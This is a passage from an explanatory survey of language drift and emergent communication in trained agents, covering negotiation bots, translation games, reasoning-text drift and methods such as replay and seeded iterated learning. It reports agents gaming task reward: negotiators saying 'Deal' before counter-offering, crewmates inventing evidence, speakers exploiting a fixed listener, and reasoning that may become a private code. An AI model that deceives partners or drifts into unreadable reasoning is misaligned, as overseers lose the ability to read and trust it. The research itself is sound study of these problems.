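Drawings can also lose their resemblance to what they depict as agents use them. *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021) studies how sketches turn into graphical symbols, whose meanings a reader would have to learn.

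### Learning a code by using it

*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could learn such a code during a task. A parent searches a 9-by-9 grid for a lost child but can see only nearby squares. The child sends one symbol to show where it is. The trained agents used nine symbols, each for a different patch of the grid. Each symbol was a vector, and similar vectors tended to stand for nearby places.

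One group of participants saw the symbols as numbered points on a map, with similar vectors close together. A second group saw the same arrangement of points, but the researchers shuffled which symbol stood for which place, differently for each person. This is a good baseline because both groups had the same number of symbols to learn, but only the first could use the arrangement as a guide.

Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after excluding incomplete sessions and failed attention checks. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. Teams needed an average of 12.74 steps with the agents' code and 13.64 with the shuffled code, a statistically significant difference. The difference came mainly from the rounds in which the person played the child, which averaged 13.09 steps with the agents' code and 14.54 with the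 shuffled code.

The agents' code had no significant advantage when people took the parent role and had to interpret the agent's symbols. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people can send messages in the code than that they can understand it. Karten and colleagues suggest that message quality matters more when the agent is searching, because a human parent keeps exploring after an unhelpful message and an agent does not.

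There was no direct evidence that teams improved over the 20 rounds, although people made decisions faster. In the child role, they sped up more with the agents' code than with the shuffled code. This suggests that the code's arrangement helped, but some of the speedup must come from getting used to the interface.

Two randomly chosen squares on this grid are about six steps apart on average, so teams with either code took more than twice as long as a parent who knew the exact location would. Some delay is unavoidable because a symbol indicates only a patch of the grid. It is unclear how much the messages helped without a comparison with teams that had none.

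Agents may have little reason to develop codes that people find easy to understand. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reviews evidence that networks and people both learn a code more easily if its messages combine reusable parts, but that networks, unlike people, can generalise without such parts.

### Warnings instead of symbols

In Karten and colleagues' second experiment, participants steered a car through a junction among five to nine cars they could not see, each driven by an agent. A program turned the agents' messages into warning triangles that showed how likely each square was to contain a car, so participants didn't have to learn any symbols. This comes close to the semantic criterion, because the display shows people the belief that a message supports, though not in words.

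The experiment compared three groups, whose agents were trained to send messages 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the time. The researchers recruited 142 people and kept 126. Participants crossed safely in 79.1, 80.1 and 74.6 per cent of rounds respectively, and the 50 per cent group decided fastest. Fewer messages therefore seem to be better for people, although the statistical test treats some 2,400 rounds as independent when only 126 people played them. Participants never saw the agents' symbols, so the experiment measures how many warnings people can handle, not whether they understand the agents' code. It also had no group without warnings.

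### Interpretability measured without people

Much of the work that describes agents' messages as interpretable for humans relies on other measures. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, first had language models play team games and recorded their English messages. They then trained smaller agents on the same games, with an extra term in the training loss:

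1 − cos( c, e )

where c is the agent's message, a vector of 256 numbers, and e is the vector that represents the language model's sentence for the same situation. To translate a message, they look up the recorded sentence whose vector is closest.

The measures of human interpretability are cosine similarity and BLEU, both calculated against the language models' sentences. No person read the messages. Training also maximised cosine similarity, so a high value shows mainly that training worked. Neither measure reliably detects a wrong translation. In one example, the agents' prey was at (1,1), but the translated message gave its position as (1,0). The message's cosine similarity was 0.81, the same as for another message that correctly gave a position of (1,3), and its BLEU score was higher, at 0.41 against 0.27.

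Li and colleagues also put two trained agents in a team with a language model, which stood in for a human teammate. The table compares them with agents trained without English, in average steps to finish (fewer is better):

| Task | Trained with English | Trained without English |
|---|---|---|
| Catching prey, agents see nearby squares | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Catching prey, agents see only their own square | 15.5 | 17.5 |
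| Search and rescue | 23.2 | 20.3 |

Each figure is an average over 24 games, and results varied so much between games that none of the three differences is clear. Using a language model in place of a person also makes the test easier, because the messages imitate sentences that language models wrote. Researchers usually make such substitutions to save money. Collecting messages from people is expensive, according to a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on training agents with messages written by a language model.

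Other studies test whether agents understand human words, not whether people understand the agents' messages. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents a small language for reporting where prey is. To demonstrate interaction with humans, they inserted the words for the four directions into the agents' messages by hand. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named, although the effect was less clear for "west". The demonstration had no human participants, and the agents had learned from descriptions generated by a program the researchers wrote, so the categories were chosen by people from the start. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) measures how often agents change their strategy after an update in English. Agents trained with language did so in 70 to 72 per cent of cases,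 compared with about 50 per cent for those trained without it.

Sometimes the claim that people can understand the messages rests on the training method. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), Du, Wu and colleagues describe their symbols as interpretable for humans because they aligned them with text from a language model. In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (2020), agents start with meanings that people understand and then adapt to each other. The researchers test whether the meanings survive by making the same substitution, such as blue for red, in the message and in the receiver's candidates. Agents that still use the words in their original sense should succeed as before. This is a sensible test of whether the words have kept their meaning, but it can't show how people would interpret them.

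Claims that a protocol is unreadable need the same scrutiny. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) calls a protocol opaque because a probe could predict the sender's situation from its symbols only 58 per cent of the time, when chance was 25 per cent. Corrected for guessing in the same way as the CrowdFlower survey, this equals knowing the answer 44 per cent of the time, which is higher than the 36 per cent for the people who read "dolphin" and "fence". The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the probe was a trained classifier rather than a person.

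## How English changes when agents are trained on each other

Agents that already know English can still need a translator, because training them for task success often changes their English until people misread it or can't read it at all. This is language drift, the loss of ordinary grammar, meaning or usage in agents that started with human language.

### Three forms of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied drift in a referential game with pairs of cartoon scenes. In most versions, the sender learned to caption the scenes in English and also learned from playing the game with a receiver that was still learning. They distinguished three forms of drift.

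Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One sender described a scene with "it is camping" and then repeated "camping" over and over. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean, as when a sender used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is grammatical and true, but it conveys more to the agents than it would to a person. One sender's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, yet the receiver picked the right one.

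A language model can help detect structural drift, because it gives ungrammatical sentences a low probability. A captioning model can do the same for semantic drift by taking the target picture into account. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect automatically, so Lazaridou and colleagues gave the same messages to people and compared their success with the receiver's:

| How the sender learned | Trained receiver | People |
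|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 77% | 78% |
| captions first, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| captions and task reward together | 94% | 71% |
| task reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |

In all three versions with task reward, the receiver did better than with plain captions, while people did worse. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Broken grammar also confuses people, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure pragmatic drift alone. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tried a sender that could only choose among human-written captions of the target, so that every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the sender chose, the receiver found the target 88 per cent of the time and people found it 92 per cent of the time. When training also changed both agents' vision networks, the receiver found it 96 per cent of the time and people 88 per cent. The four-point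 fall for people could be chance, but the receiver's eight-point lead probably isn't. Most likely, the choice of caption had come to convey something beyond its words. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that "Mike has a hat" might have meant a yellow hat, or a picture with darker pixels.

Such a sentence, read as ordinary English, is a poor translation of the agent's message under the semantic criterion. A person reading it can't tell which of two pictures it refers to, while the receiving agent is nearly certain, so the divergence between their beliefs is about log 2.

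### How two agents can swap "red" and "blue"

Task reward depends only on what the receiver does, so it can't penalise a change in the language that both agents have absorbed. Suppose a sender sees a red or a blue object, each equally often, and says "red" or "blue". The receiver then picks one of the two objects. Let p be the probability that the sender uses the ordinary word, and q the probability that the receiver takes a word in its ordinary sense. The expected reward is

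pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is 1 when both agents speak ordinary English (p = q = 1). It is also 1 when both have swapped the words (p = q = 0), although a person listening in would pick the wrong object every time.

If only one agent has swapped, the reward is 0, and if both are halfway it is 1/2. Agents that start with good English are therefore unlikely to swap two words directly, but a spare word offers a way round:

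1. Nothing in the game is green, so the receiver's response to "green" has never mattered. If it happens to pick the red object, the sender can start saying "green" for red objects at no cost.
2. "Red" is now out of use, so the receiver's response to it can change freely. Once the receiver picks blue objects on hearing it, the sender can use "red" for those.
3. This frees "blue", which the agents can adopt for red objects in the same way.

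The reward is 1 at every step. Real vocabularies have thousands of words, most of which any one task hardly uses.

Keeping the receiver fixed prevents all this. With q = 1 the expected reward is simply p, so only ordinary English earns full marks.

Only the labels have changed, not the agents' categories, as with the relabelled copy of protocol A in the four-object game.

### Agents that negotiate

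*Deal or No Deal?* (Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports drift in agents trained to bargain. Two players see the same set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and exchange messages to decide how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each. At the end, each player separately enters the agreed deal, and both get nothing if the entries differ or they fail to agree.

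In the supervised stage, a network learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, word by word. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In the reinforcement stage, it practised against another agent and learned from its score. The update for each word it had written was proportional to

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ) × ∇ log p(word)

where r is the agent's score, μ its average score so far, T the length of the dialogue and t the word's position in it. With γ set to 0.95, a word 20 places from the end gets about 36 per cent of the full credit. Every word in a better-than-average negotiation becomes likelier, whether or not it helped, and nothing in the formula rewards English.

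When both agents learned this way, their language diverged from English. To limit this, Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed as the supervised model and made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. The language still drifted modestly. Perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though they point out that some of this increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

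Training against a fixed supervised model made the agent better at negotiating with that model but worse at negotiating with people. Against the model, it averaged 7.1 points, up from 5.4 for the supervised version. Against people, the average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5 to 67.3 per cent. The agent had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked better on the supervised model than on people.

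A version that also simulated how the conversation might continue sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent's training favoured these openings as a way to get offers accepted, because in the human dialogues they usually come at the end and partners rarely reply with more bargaining. The words were ordinary English, but the agent no longer used them to agree. An agent trained with a fixed partner adapts its language to that partner's habits, which may differ from people's.

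### The bots that Facebook did not shut down

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quotes the Sun asking whether machines were taking over, and prints the transcript behind the excitement, which includes a line beginning "balls have zero to me to me to me".

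The transcript is genuine. Lewis's talk slides, *Deal of No Deal?*, show nearly the same lines as output from reinforcement training, followed by the two steps for keeping the language human-like. But he told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and the project had not been shut down. Some early experiments had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and added known techniques to keep the English usable. A Facebook spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that a private language was not what the researchers had set out to study.

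The dates are also evidence against an emergency shutdown. Facebook described the divergence and the fixed partner in a blog post in mid-June, weeks before the alarming headlines. The Register attributes the episode to a software bug, but Lewis attributes it to an incomplete reward.

Whether the gibberish was a language is less clear. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained the principle at the time with the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five items. Repetition may have stood for quantity in some messages, but Kahn's translation accounts for only three of the five uses of "i". The line about balls repeats "to me" eight times, but a game has at most seven items. Some of the repetition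 may have conveyed nothing. A simple test would be to compare the number of repetitions with the deals the agents reached.

Kahn recalls the episode because of a similar alarm in 2026, when agents on the social network Moltbook seemed to ask for private channels. He points out that these agents were language models whose training was over and that they were not learning from their conversations. They were therefore not undergoing the kind of training that changed the negotiators' English.

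### Measuring drift through a second translator

It is hard to measure how far a negotiator's message has drifted, because nobody knows exactly what it should have said. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, solved this by making translation itself the game:

1. The first agent receives a French sentence and writes an English one.
2. The second agent receives only the English and translates it into German.
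3. The second agent learns from the correct German translation.
4. The first agent's reward is log p(German | English), the log probability that the second agent gives to the correct German sentence after reading the English.

Both agents had already learned to translate by training on transcribed talks. The game used captions in all three languages for about 30,000 photographs. The reward did not depend on the human English captions, so Lee and colleagues could use them to measure drift. They also limited each English message to the length of the French sentence, because the first agent otherwise kept repeating words.

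The researchers tried two additions to the reward. The first was the log probability of the message under a language model, which is high for fluent English. The second, visual grounding, was a score from a network that matches captions with pictures, and it was higher when the message fitted the photograph better. The table gives BLEU scores against the human translations. The ranges cover language models trained on four different collections of text.

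| Training | English messages | German output |
|---|---|---|
| before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| both learn, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| with visual grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| with a language model | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| with both | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

With task reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points while the English score fell by more than half. Drift contributed little to the improvement in German, since training only the second agent had already raised the score by 6.1 points. The agents that stayed closest to English also produced the best German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by giving the agents fewer possible messages to search through.

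The language model restored fluency much more than meaning, as Lee and colleagues found by checking how often the agent used the same word as the human translator:

| Kind of word | Task reward only | With a language model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

Agents trained with a language model recovered the little words that make a sentence grammatical, but they recovered hardly any nouns or verbs and lost adjectives. For an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the agent trained on task reward alone began its message "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table". The agent trained with a language model wrote an almost grammatical sentence but left out "black", and the German translation then left it out too. This agent also added stray quotation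 marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions.

In principle, a sentence's meaning can drift any distance while a language model still scores it as likely English. Lee and colleagues imagine agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Their actual agents did not drift that far, and still used the sentence about the old man to describe an old man.

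Adding grounding raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points in all five comparisons, four with different language models and one with none. Each gain is about as large as the variation between the three training runs, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single gain.

The clearest example of a word changing meaning is "punk". One model trained on task reward alone used it for children, although no training text linked the two. It wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent correctly produced the German for "a child is sitting on a rock". Among 35 captions that mention a child, the model used "punk" 15 times. Lee and colleagues saw no such case in the model trained with both constraints.

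"Punk" was probably a spare word, like those that made it possible to swap "red" and "blue". After the game, the agents trained on task reward alone used more distinct words across the captions than before (3,197, up from 2,867), but fewer in each sentence. The German suggests that "punk" stood for a familiar category, so a revised dictionary might be enough to read it. Confirming this would also require knowing how often the model used "punk" for adults and what it wrote in the other 20 cases.

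### Reasoning text in a single model

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, discuss how this affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but lowered the model's performance.

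Language mixing is mild compared with "punk". If the Chinese words keep their usual meanings, a bilingual reader can follow the text. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also switch languages, and do not settle how far language mixing counts as drift.

They also argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable. They define drift as the KL divergence between what people and the model would write in response to a question, counting both the reasoning and the answer. They prove that rewarding only the answer allows drift to grow without limit, while training on a fixed set of examples does not. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, which people don't always do, so a model can always earn more reward by drifting further from them.

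The last result has less to do with readability than it seems, because the answers alone can produce it. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If drift is measured only on the answers, it is 0.37 nats for a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time and 1.06 nats for one that is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. It keeps rising as the model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, however clearly the model writes.

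Sullivan and Koller reply that on very hard problems people mostly write faulty reasoning. If a model kept writing that faulty reasoning but gave correct answers, its text would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English that people could follow. Their measure would count this as drift because people seldom write such reasoning themselves. A lower ceiling on reward also doesn't mean that constraints always hurt in practice. Lee and colleagues' agents never got near the ceiling and did better with constraints. The DeepSeek result is better evidence that constraints can hurt performance, but it concerns one model and one kind of constraint.

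Sullivan and Koller also trained models themselves. They report that when the task required behaviour the original model lacked, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under training on examples. Runs that started from the same model and used the same data drifted in different ways. One small model, asked about the cost of grooming a dog, confused it with the cost of the dog.

A different approach is to test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions. The researchers gave two small models longer and longer portions of each correct solution and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this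 measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third.

Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness to the small models. The rank correlation across the 12 models is only about −0.17, which is compatible with no relationship. The study also compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show how reinforcement learning changed any of them. A low usefulness score may mean that a model skips steps rather than that its words have changed.

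Unlike messages between two agents, reasoning text is written and read by the same network, so researchers can't hold the partner fixed as Lewis and colleagues did. The model can also still see the question, whereas Lee and colleagues' second agent never saw the French. The text therefore doesn't have to convey the question, and an unreadable passage may be a private code or may do nothing. Jose (2025), whose work Sullivan and Koller review, found that removing unreadable passages considerably lowered performance. This suggests that at least some of them help the model, although removing text can also disrupt a network for other reasons.

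## Methods that keep the agents' English meaningful

Task reward alone doesn't encourage two agents to keep using "red" for red things if another word would work as well, so preserving ordinary English requires some further incentive or constraint. Researchers have tried keeping the agents' words close to human text, favoring language that a learner picks up most easily, training the agents on several tasks at once, and having them choose from sentences they cannot alter.

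### Replaying human text

The simplest method is to keep training on human examples during the game. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, write the loss as

L = L_task + α × L_text

L_task falls as the agents get better at the task. L_text is the cross-entropy on the human text from which they first learned English. It is the average of −log P(w) over the words w in that text, where P(w) is the probability the agent gives to w. The weight α sets how much the human text counts.

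This loss limits how much the agents can forget, as does the training on fixed examples that Sullivan and Koller analysed. If L_task is never negative and training never raises L above its starting value L₀, L_text can't exceed L₀/α. But the limit applies only to the replayed text. If that text consists of talks and the game is about photographs, the agents can remain good at the language of talks while changing what they say about dogs.

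A close relative of replay is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the agent as it was before the game. Lu and colleagues show that the two methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. If Q is the distribution of human text or of the reference model's text, and P is the agent's, then

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q log Q − Σ Q log P

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log P − Σ P log Q

The term Σ Q log Q doesn't depend on the agent, so minimising the first divergence amounts to replay. Minimising the second rewards the agent for text that is likely under the reference model, with a bonus for variety.

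Suppose people call red objects "red" and "crimson" equally often, and "punk" once in ten thousand times. If an agent says "punk" 10 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between "red" and "crimson", the replay divergence is only 0.10 nats, while the reference penalty is 0.60. If the agent instead drops "crimson" altogether, the replay divergence is infinite and the penalty is 0.69. Replay is therefore much better at stopping agents from losing words than from adding a few odd uses.

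The reference model's input also matters. Lu and colleagues tried the penalty with a language model that was given only the English message, and the penalty did worse than no remedy, mainly because of the bonus for variety. It helped without the bonus, but a model that isn't given the situation can't be used to check whether a fluent sentence is about the right thing.

### Seeded iterated learning

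Lu and colleagues' own method, seeded iterated learning, uses no human text after the start. It borrows from a theory of language evolution, which holds that regular patterns survive being passed from one learner to the next better than irregular ones do. The agents that the method keeps are called students, and each round runs like this:

1. Copy the student sender and receiver. The copies are the teachers.
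2. Train the teachers together on the task alone for k₁ steps.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many situations, choosing the likeliest word each time.
4. Train the student sender to imitate these messages for k₂ steps.
5. Train the student receiver on the task with the student sender's messages, while the sender stays fixed.
6. Discard the teachers and start again from the students.

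The imitation stage is short, so the student should learn the teacher's regular patterns but few of its recent oddities. In Lee and colleagues' game, which translates French into German through English, the teachers trained for 4,000 steps and the student sender imitated them for only 200.

Lu and colleagues first tried this in a version of Lewis's signalling game with 3,125 objects. Each object has five properties with five possible values, and the correct language has one word per value. After pretraining on only ten objects, the agents got about 65 per cent of both the words and the properties right. Task reward alone improved both scores, but the receiver got more properties right than the sender got words, so it must have recovered some properties from wrong words. Replay left the same gap. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher than either method on both words and properties.

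Teachers that trained for too long had already drifted by the time the student imitated them. Long imitation did no harm when the student saw only the teacher's most likely words, a result the theory had not predicted. It lowered the language score when the student learned the teacher's full probabilities, as one would expect if the student was then copying the teacher's oddities too.

The translation game gave these results:

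| Training | German output (BLEU) | English messages (BLEU) | Language model's loss on messages | Photograph identified from message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the game | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| only the receiver learns | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| replay, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| replay, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
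| replay, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

A lower loss means more fluent English, and a network trained to match captions with pictures tried to identify the photograph from each message. Seeded iterated learning produced the best German without lowering the English score. It made the messages more fluent than before the game, but the network was no better at identifying the photograph from them, so the method seems to favour regular English over accurate English. It also handled rare words badly. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the sender wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

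In a small test, 22 people compared pairs of English translations. When they could also see the French, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from task reward alone in 88 per cent of comparisons, but preferred the human caption to translations from seeded iterated learning in 77 per cent. Most of the differences between seeded iterated learning, replay and the untrained sender could be due to chance.

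The scores in the table come from the best point in each run, which makes replay look better than it is. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the English of agents trained with replay collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. They also found a weakness in seeded iterated learning, whose senders gave human translations a lower probability than senders trained with replay did.

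Lu and colleagues suspected that the talks used for replay and the captions used in the game were pulling the network in different directions. They measured the angle between the two parts of each update. The parts were roughly at right angles early in training and began to point in opposite directions at about the time the English collapsed. This fits their suspicion, although the collapse could also have caused the conflict.

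Lu and colleagues combined the methods by training the teacher with the replay loss and letting the student only imitate. The combination avoided the collapse and had the highest English score of all the methods, with German about as good. It also gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, though not as high as replay did. Adding human text to the student's training data instead of the teacher's was unstable and worked less well. They suggest that mixing two styles makes it harder for the student to find the regular patterns.

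### Several tasks for one receiver

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, start by observing that human words keep their meanings even as people use them for different tasks. In their simplest game, a sender sees a triangle or a square and tells a receiver "push red" or "push blue". The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square. Let p be the probability that the sender names the correct button, and q the probability that the receiver pushes the button named. The expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), as in the earlier game with red and blue objects.

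Training moves p at a rate proportional to 2q − 1, and q at a rate proportional to 2p − 1, so p + q moves away from 1. Both agents end up using ordinary English if the sum starts above 1, and with the words swapped if it starts below 1. For example, a receiver that starts out obeying 70 per cent of the time will unlearn English if its sender starts out naming the right button 20 per cent of the time, but not if the sender starts at 40 per cent.

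Now add a second task in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. It has its own sender but shares the receiver. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two senders say "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Apart from a common factor, the rates of change are:

- for p₁: 2q − 1
- for p₂: −(2q − 1)
- for q: 2(p₁ − p₂)

If the senders start out alike, p₁ − p₂ is zero and the receiver doesn't change at first, because the effects of the two tasks cancel out. Meanwhile, both senders adapt to the receiver. If q is above one half, p₁ rises and p₂ falls, and this difference then pushes q towards 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that under these conditions the receiver always keeps the ordinary meanings, however badly the senders start, so the sender that was right only 20 per cent of the time can no longer corrupt it.

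With the second task, all three agents can still earn full reward using the swapped language, if the receiver pushes blue on hearing "push red" and both senders allow for this. The second task only keeps agents that start near English from ending up with the swapped language, and only if the senders start out alike. For example, the receiver would drift with p₁ at 0.1, p₂ at 0.9 and q at 0.55. In practice, the senders can easily be made alike by starting them all from the same pretrained network.

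Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a sender gives orders and a receiver controls an army. Both agents first learned to imitate people from about 76,000 recorded orders and the actions that followed. The sender could only choose among the 500 most common human orders, which kept its messages grammatical, though their meanings could still drift. The tasks were versions of the game that differed in which units beat which.

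To measure drift, they paired each receiver with a sender it had not trained with. The table gives the percentage of games won:

| New sender | One set of rules, 15,000 games | One set of rules, 45,000 games | Three sets of rules, 45,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitates people | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| trained on variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| trained on variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| trained on variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

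Receivers trained on three sets of rules won 12 to 15 percentage points more often than those trained on one, but they had also played three times as many games. With the same total number of games, the advantage was only 1.5 to 4.2 points. Winning also depends on how well the receiver plays, so the table measures drift only indirectly.

Jacob and colleagues also tested more directly whether the receiver built the unit that an order named. They added up the proportion of wrong units built for each unit named, and the total was 2.98 for the receiver trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the one trained on three. If the total covers the six kinds of unit they mention, the first receiver built the wrong unit about half the time and the second about a third of the time. Some of these mismatches may already have been in the human games, where a player could ignore an order.

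Some words may drift more than others because training rewards certain mistakes. "Swordman" drifted more than most words, and Jacob and colleagues point out that spearmen are slightly stronger in this game. A receiver that mistook "swordman" for "spearman" would therefore win more often, and training would reinforce the mistake.

### Choosing among captions

A sender can also learn to choose among messages while the model that writes them stays fixed. For a game with cartoon scenes, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioning model on human captions and then froze it. The model wrote 20 captions for each target, and a separate network called a reranker learned from task reward which one to send.

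They tried two kinds of reranker. One, the direct reranker, looks at both pictures together and gives each caption a score. The other, called the noisy-channel reranker, chooses the caption s with the highest value of

p(t | s) × p(s | picture of t)

where t is the target. The first factor is the probability that an imagined receiver would pick the target after reading the caption, and the second is the captioning model's own probability for the caption. The sender learns its model of the imagined receiver during the game.

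Lazaridou and colleagues compared the rerankers with senders whose captioning network changed during the game. They collected 400 human answers for each sender trained with a learning receiver. They also repeated the training with a fixed receiver that had learned from human captions beforehand. The table gives the percentage of targets found:

| Sender | Learning receiver | People | Fixed receiver | People |
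|---|---|---|---|---|
| captions first, then reward with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 | 81 | 75 |
| captions and reward together | 94 | 71 | 80 | 68 |
| direct reranker | 92 | 81 | 93 | 86 |
| noisy-channel reranker | 83 | 86 | 88 | 87 |

The two columns for people correspond to the two kinds of training. Both senders whose captioning network changed during the game did worse with people than plain captions, which scored 78 per cent, even though one sender was penalised for leaving its original language and the other kept learning from human captions. The noisy-channel reranker scored 86 per cent, significantly better than plain captions and close to the 87 per cent for human captions chosen to overlap as little as possible with captions of the distractor.

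With a learning receiver, the direct reranker did 11 points better with its partner than with people, while the noisy-channel reranker did slightly better with people. One likely reason is that the noisy-channel reranker compares a caption with each picture separately, which makes it harder to use the caption as an arbitrary signal for a particular pair of pictures. The direct reranker, which used "tree" for the ground, has no such restriction.

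Fixing the receiver did not remove the gap between agents and people. The direct reranker still did 7 points better with the fixed receiver than with people, and the sender trained on both captions and reward did 12 points better. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed listener largely prevents changes in meaning, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit oddities in the listener's behaviour. A fixed receiver ties words to its own understanding of English, which is limited by its training.

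Rerankers need at least one good caption among the 20 they choose from. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to work poorly with a more general language model, because its sentences might not fit the picture at all.

### Newer language models

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) needed several remedies at once. Their models play a version of Among Us in which four crewmates must work out through discussion which of the five players is killing them. A crewmate's message earns a reward equal to the resulting change in the total probability that living crewmates assign to the true killer.

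During development, the crewmates wrote random text after a few rounds of training when the KL penalty for diverging from the original language model was too weak. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. Keeping one crewmate fixed prevented this, because that crewmate did not learn to stay silent. The models also began to use game commands in conversation. Training them to keep predicting their next observations stopped this.

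With the extra rewards for discussion, crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both versions used the KL penalty, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the remedies. Although the messages stayed in English, crewmates often invented evidence to get the right player voted out. A person could understand these sentences and still form false beliefs, as with "few" for the hexagon.

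Another approach checks words instead of changing how agents learn them. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on shared events and lets them rely only on terms they apply similarly enough. The agents retest terms later in case the meanings have drifted. This reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent with fine-tuned language models. But two agents that had both swapped "red" and "blue" would agree perfectly, so keeping the words readable for people would require testing against people's judgments too.

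The need for remedies may depend on how much new behaviour a task demands. Sullivan and Koller judged drift by how well other models could guess the answer from part of the reasoning. Under reinforcement learning, they found extra drift in two small models that had to learn much of the task from scratch, but almost none in a third, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering.

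### Which kind of drift each method prevents

Keeping messages grammatical was much easier than keeping them understandable. Lazaridou and colleagues measured fluency by the log probability of a message under a language model. It fell from about −9 for plain captions to −442 with task reward alone. The KL penalty brought it back to −12, but people's success rose only from 62 to 69 per cent. When agents were trained on captions and reward together, giving captions ten times as much weight improved fluency from −18 to −11, but people's success went from 71 to 69 per cent.

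| Method | Grammar | Word meanings | Private meanings in true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| replay | preserved, but may collapse late | preserved until then, if α is large enough | agents still understood more than people |
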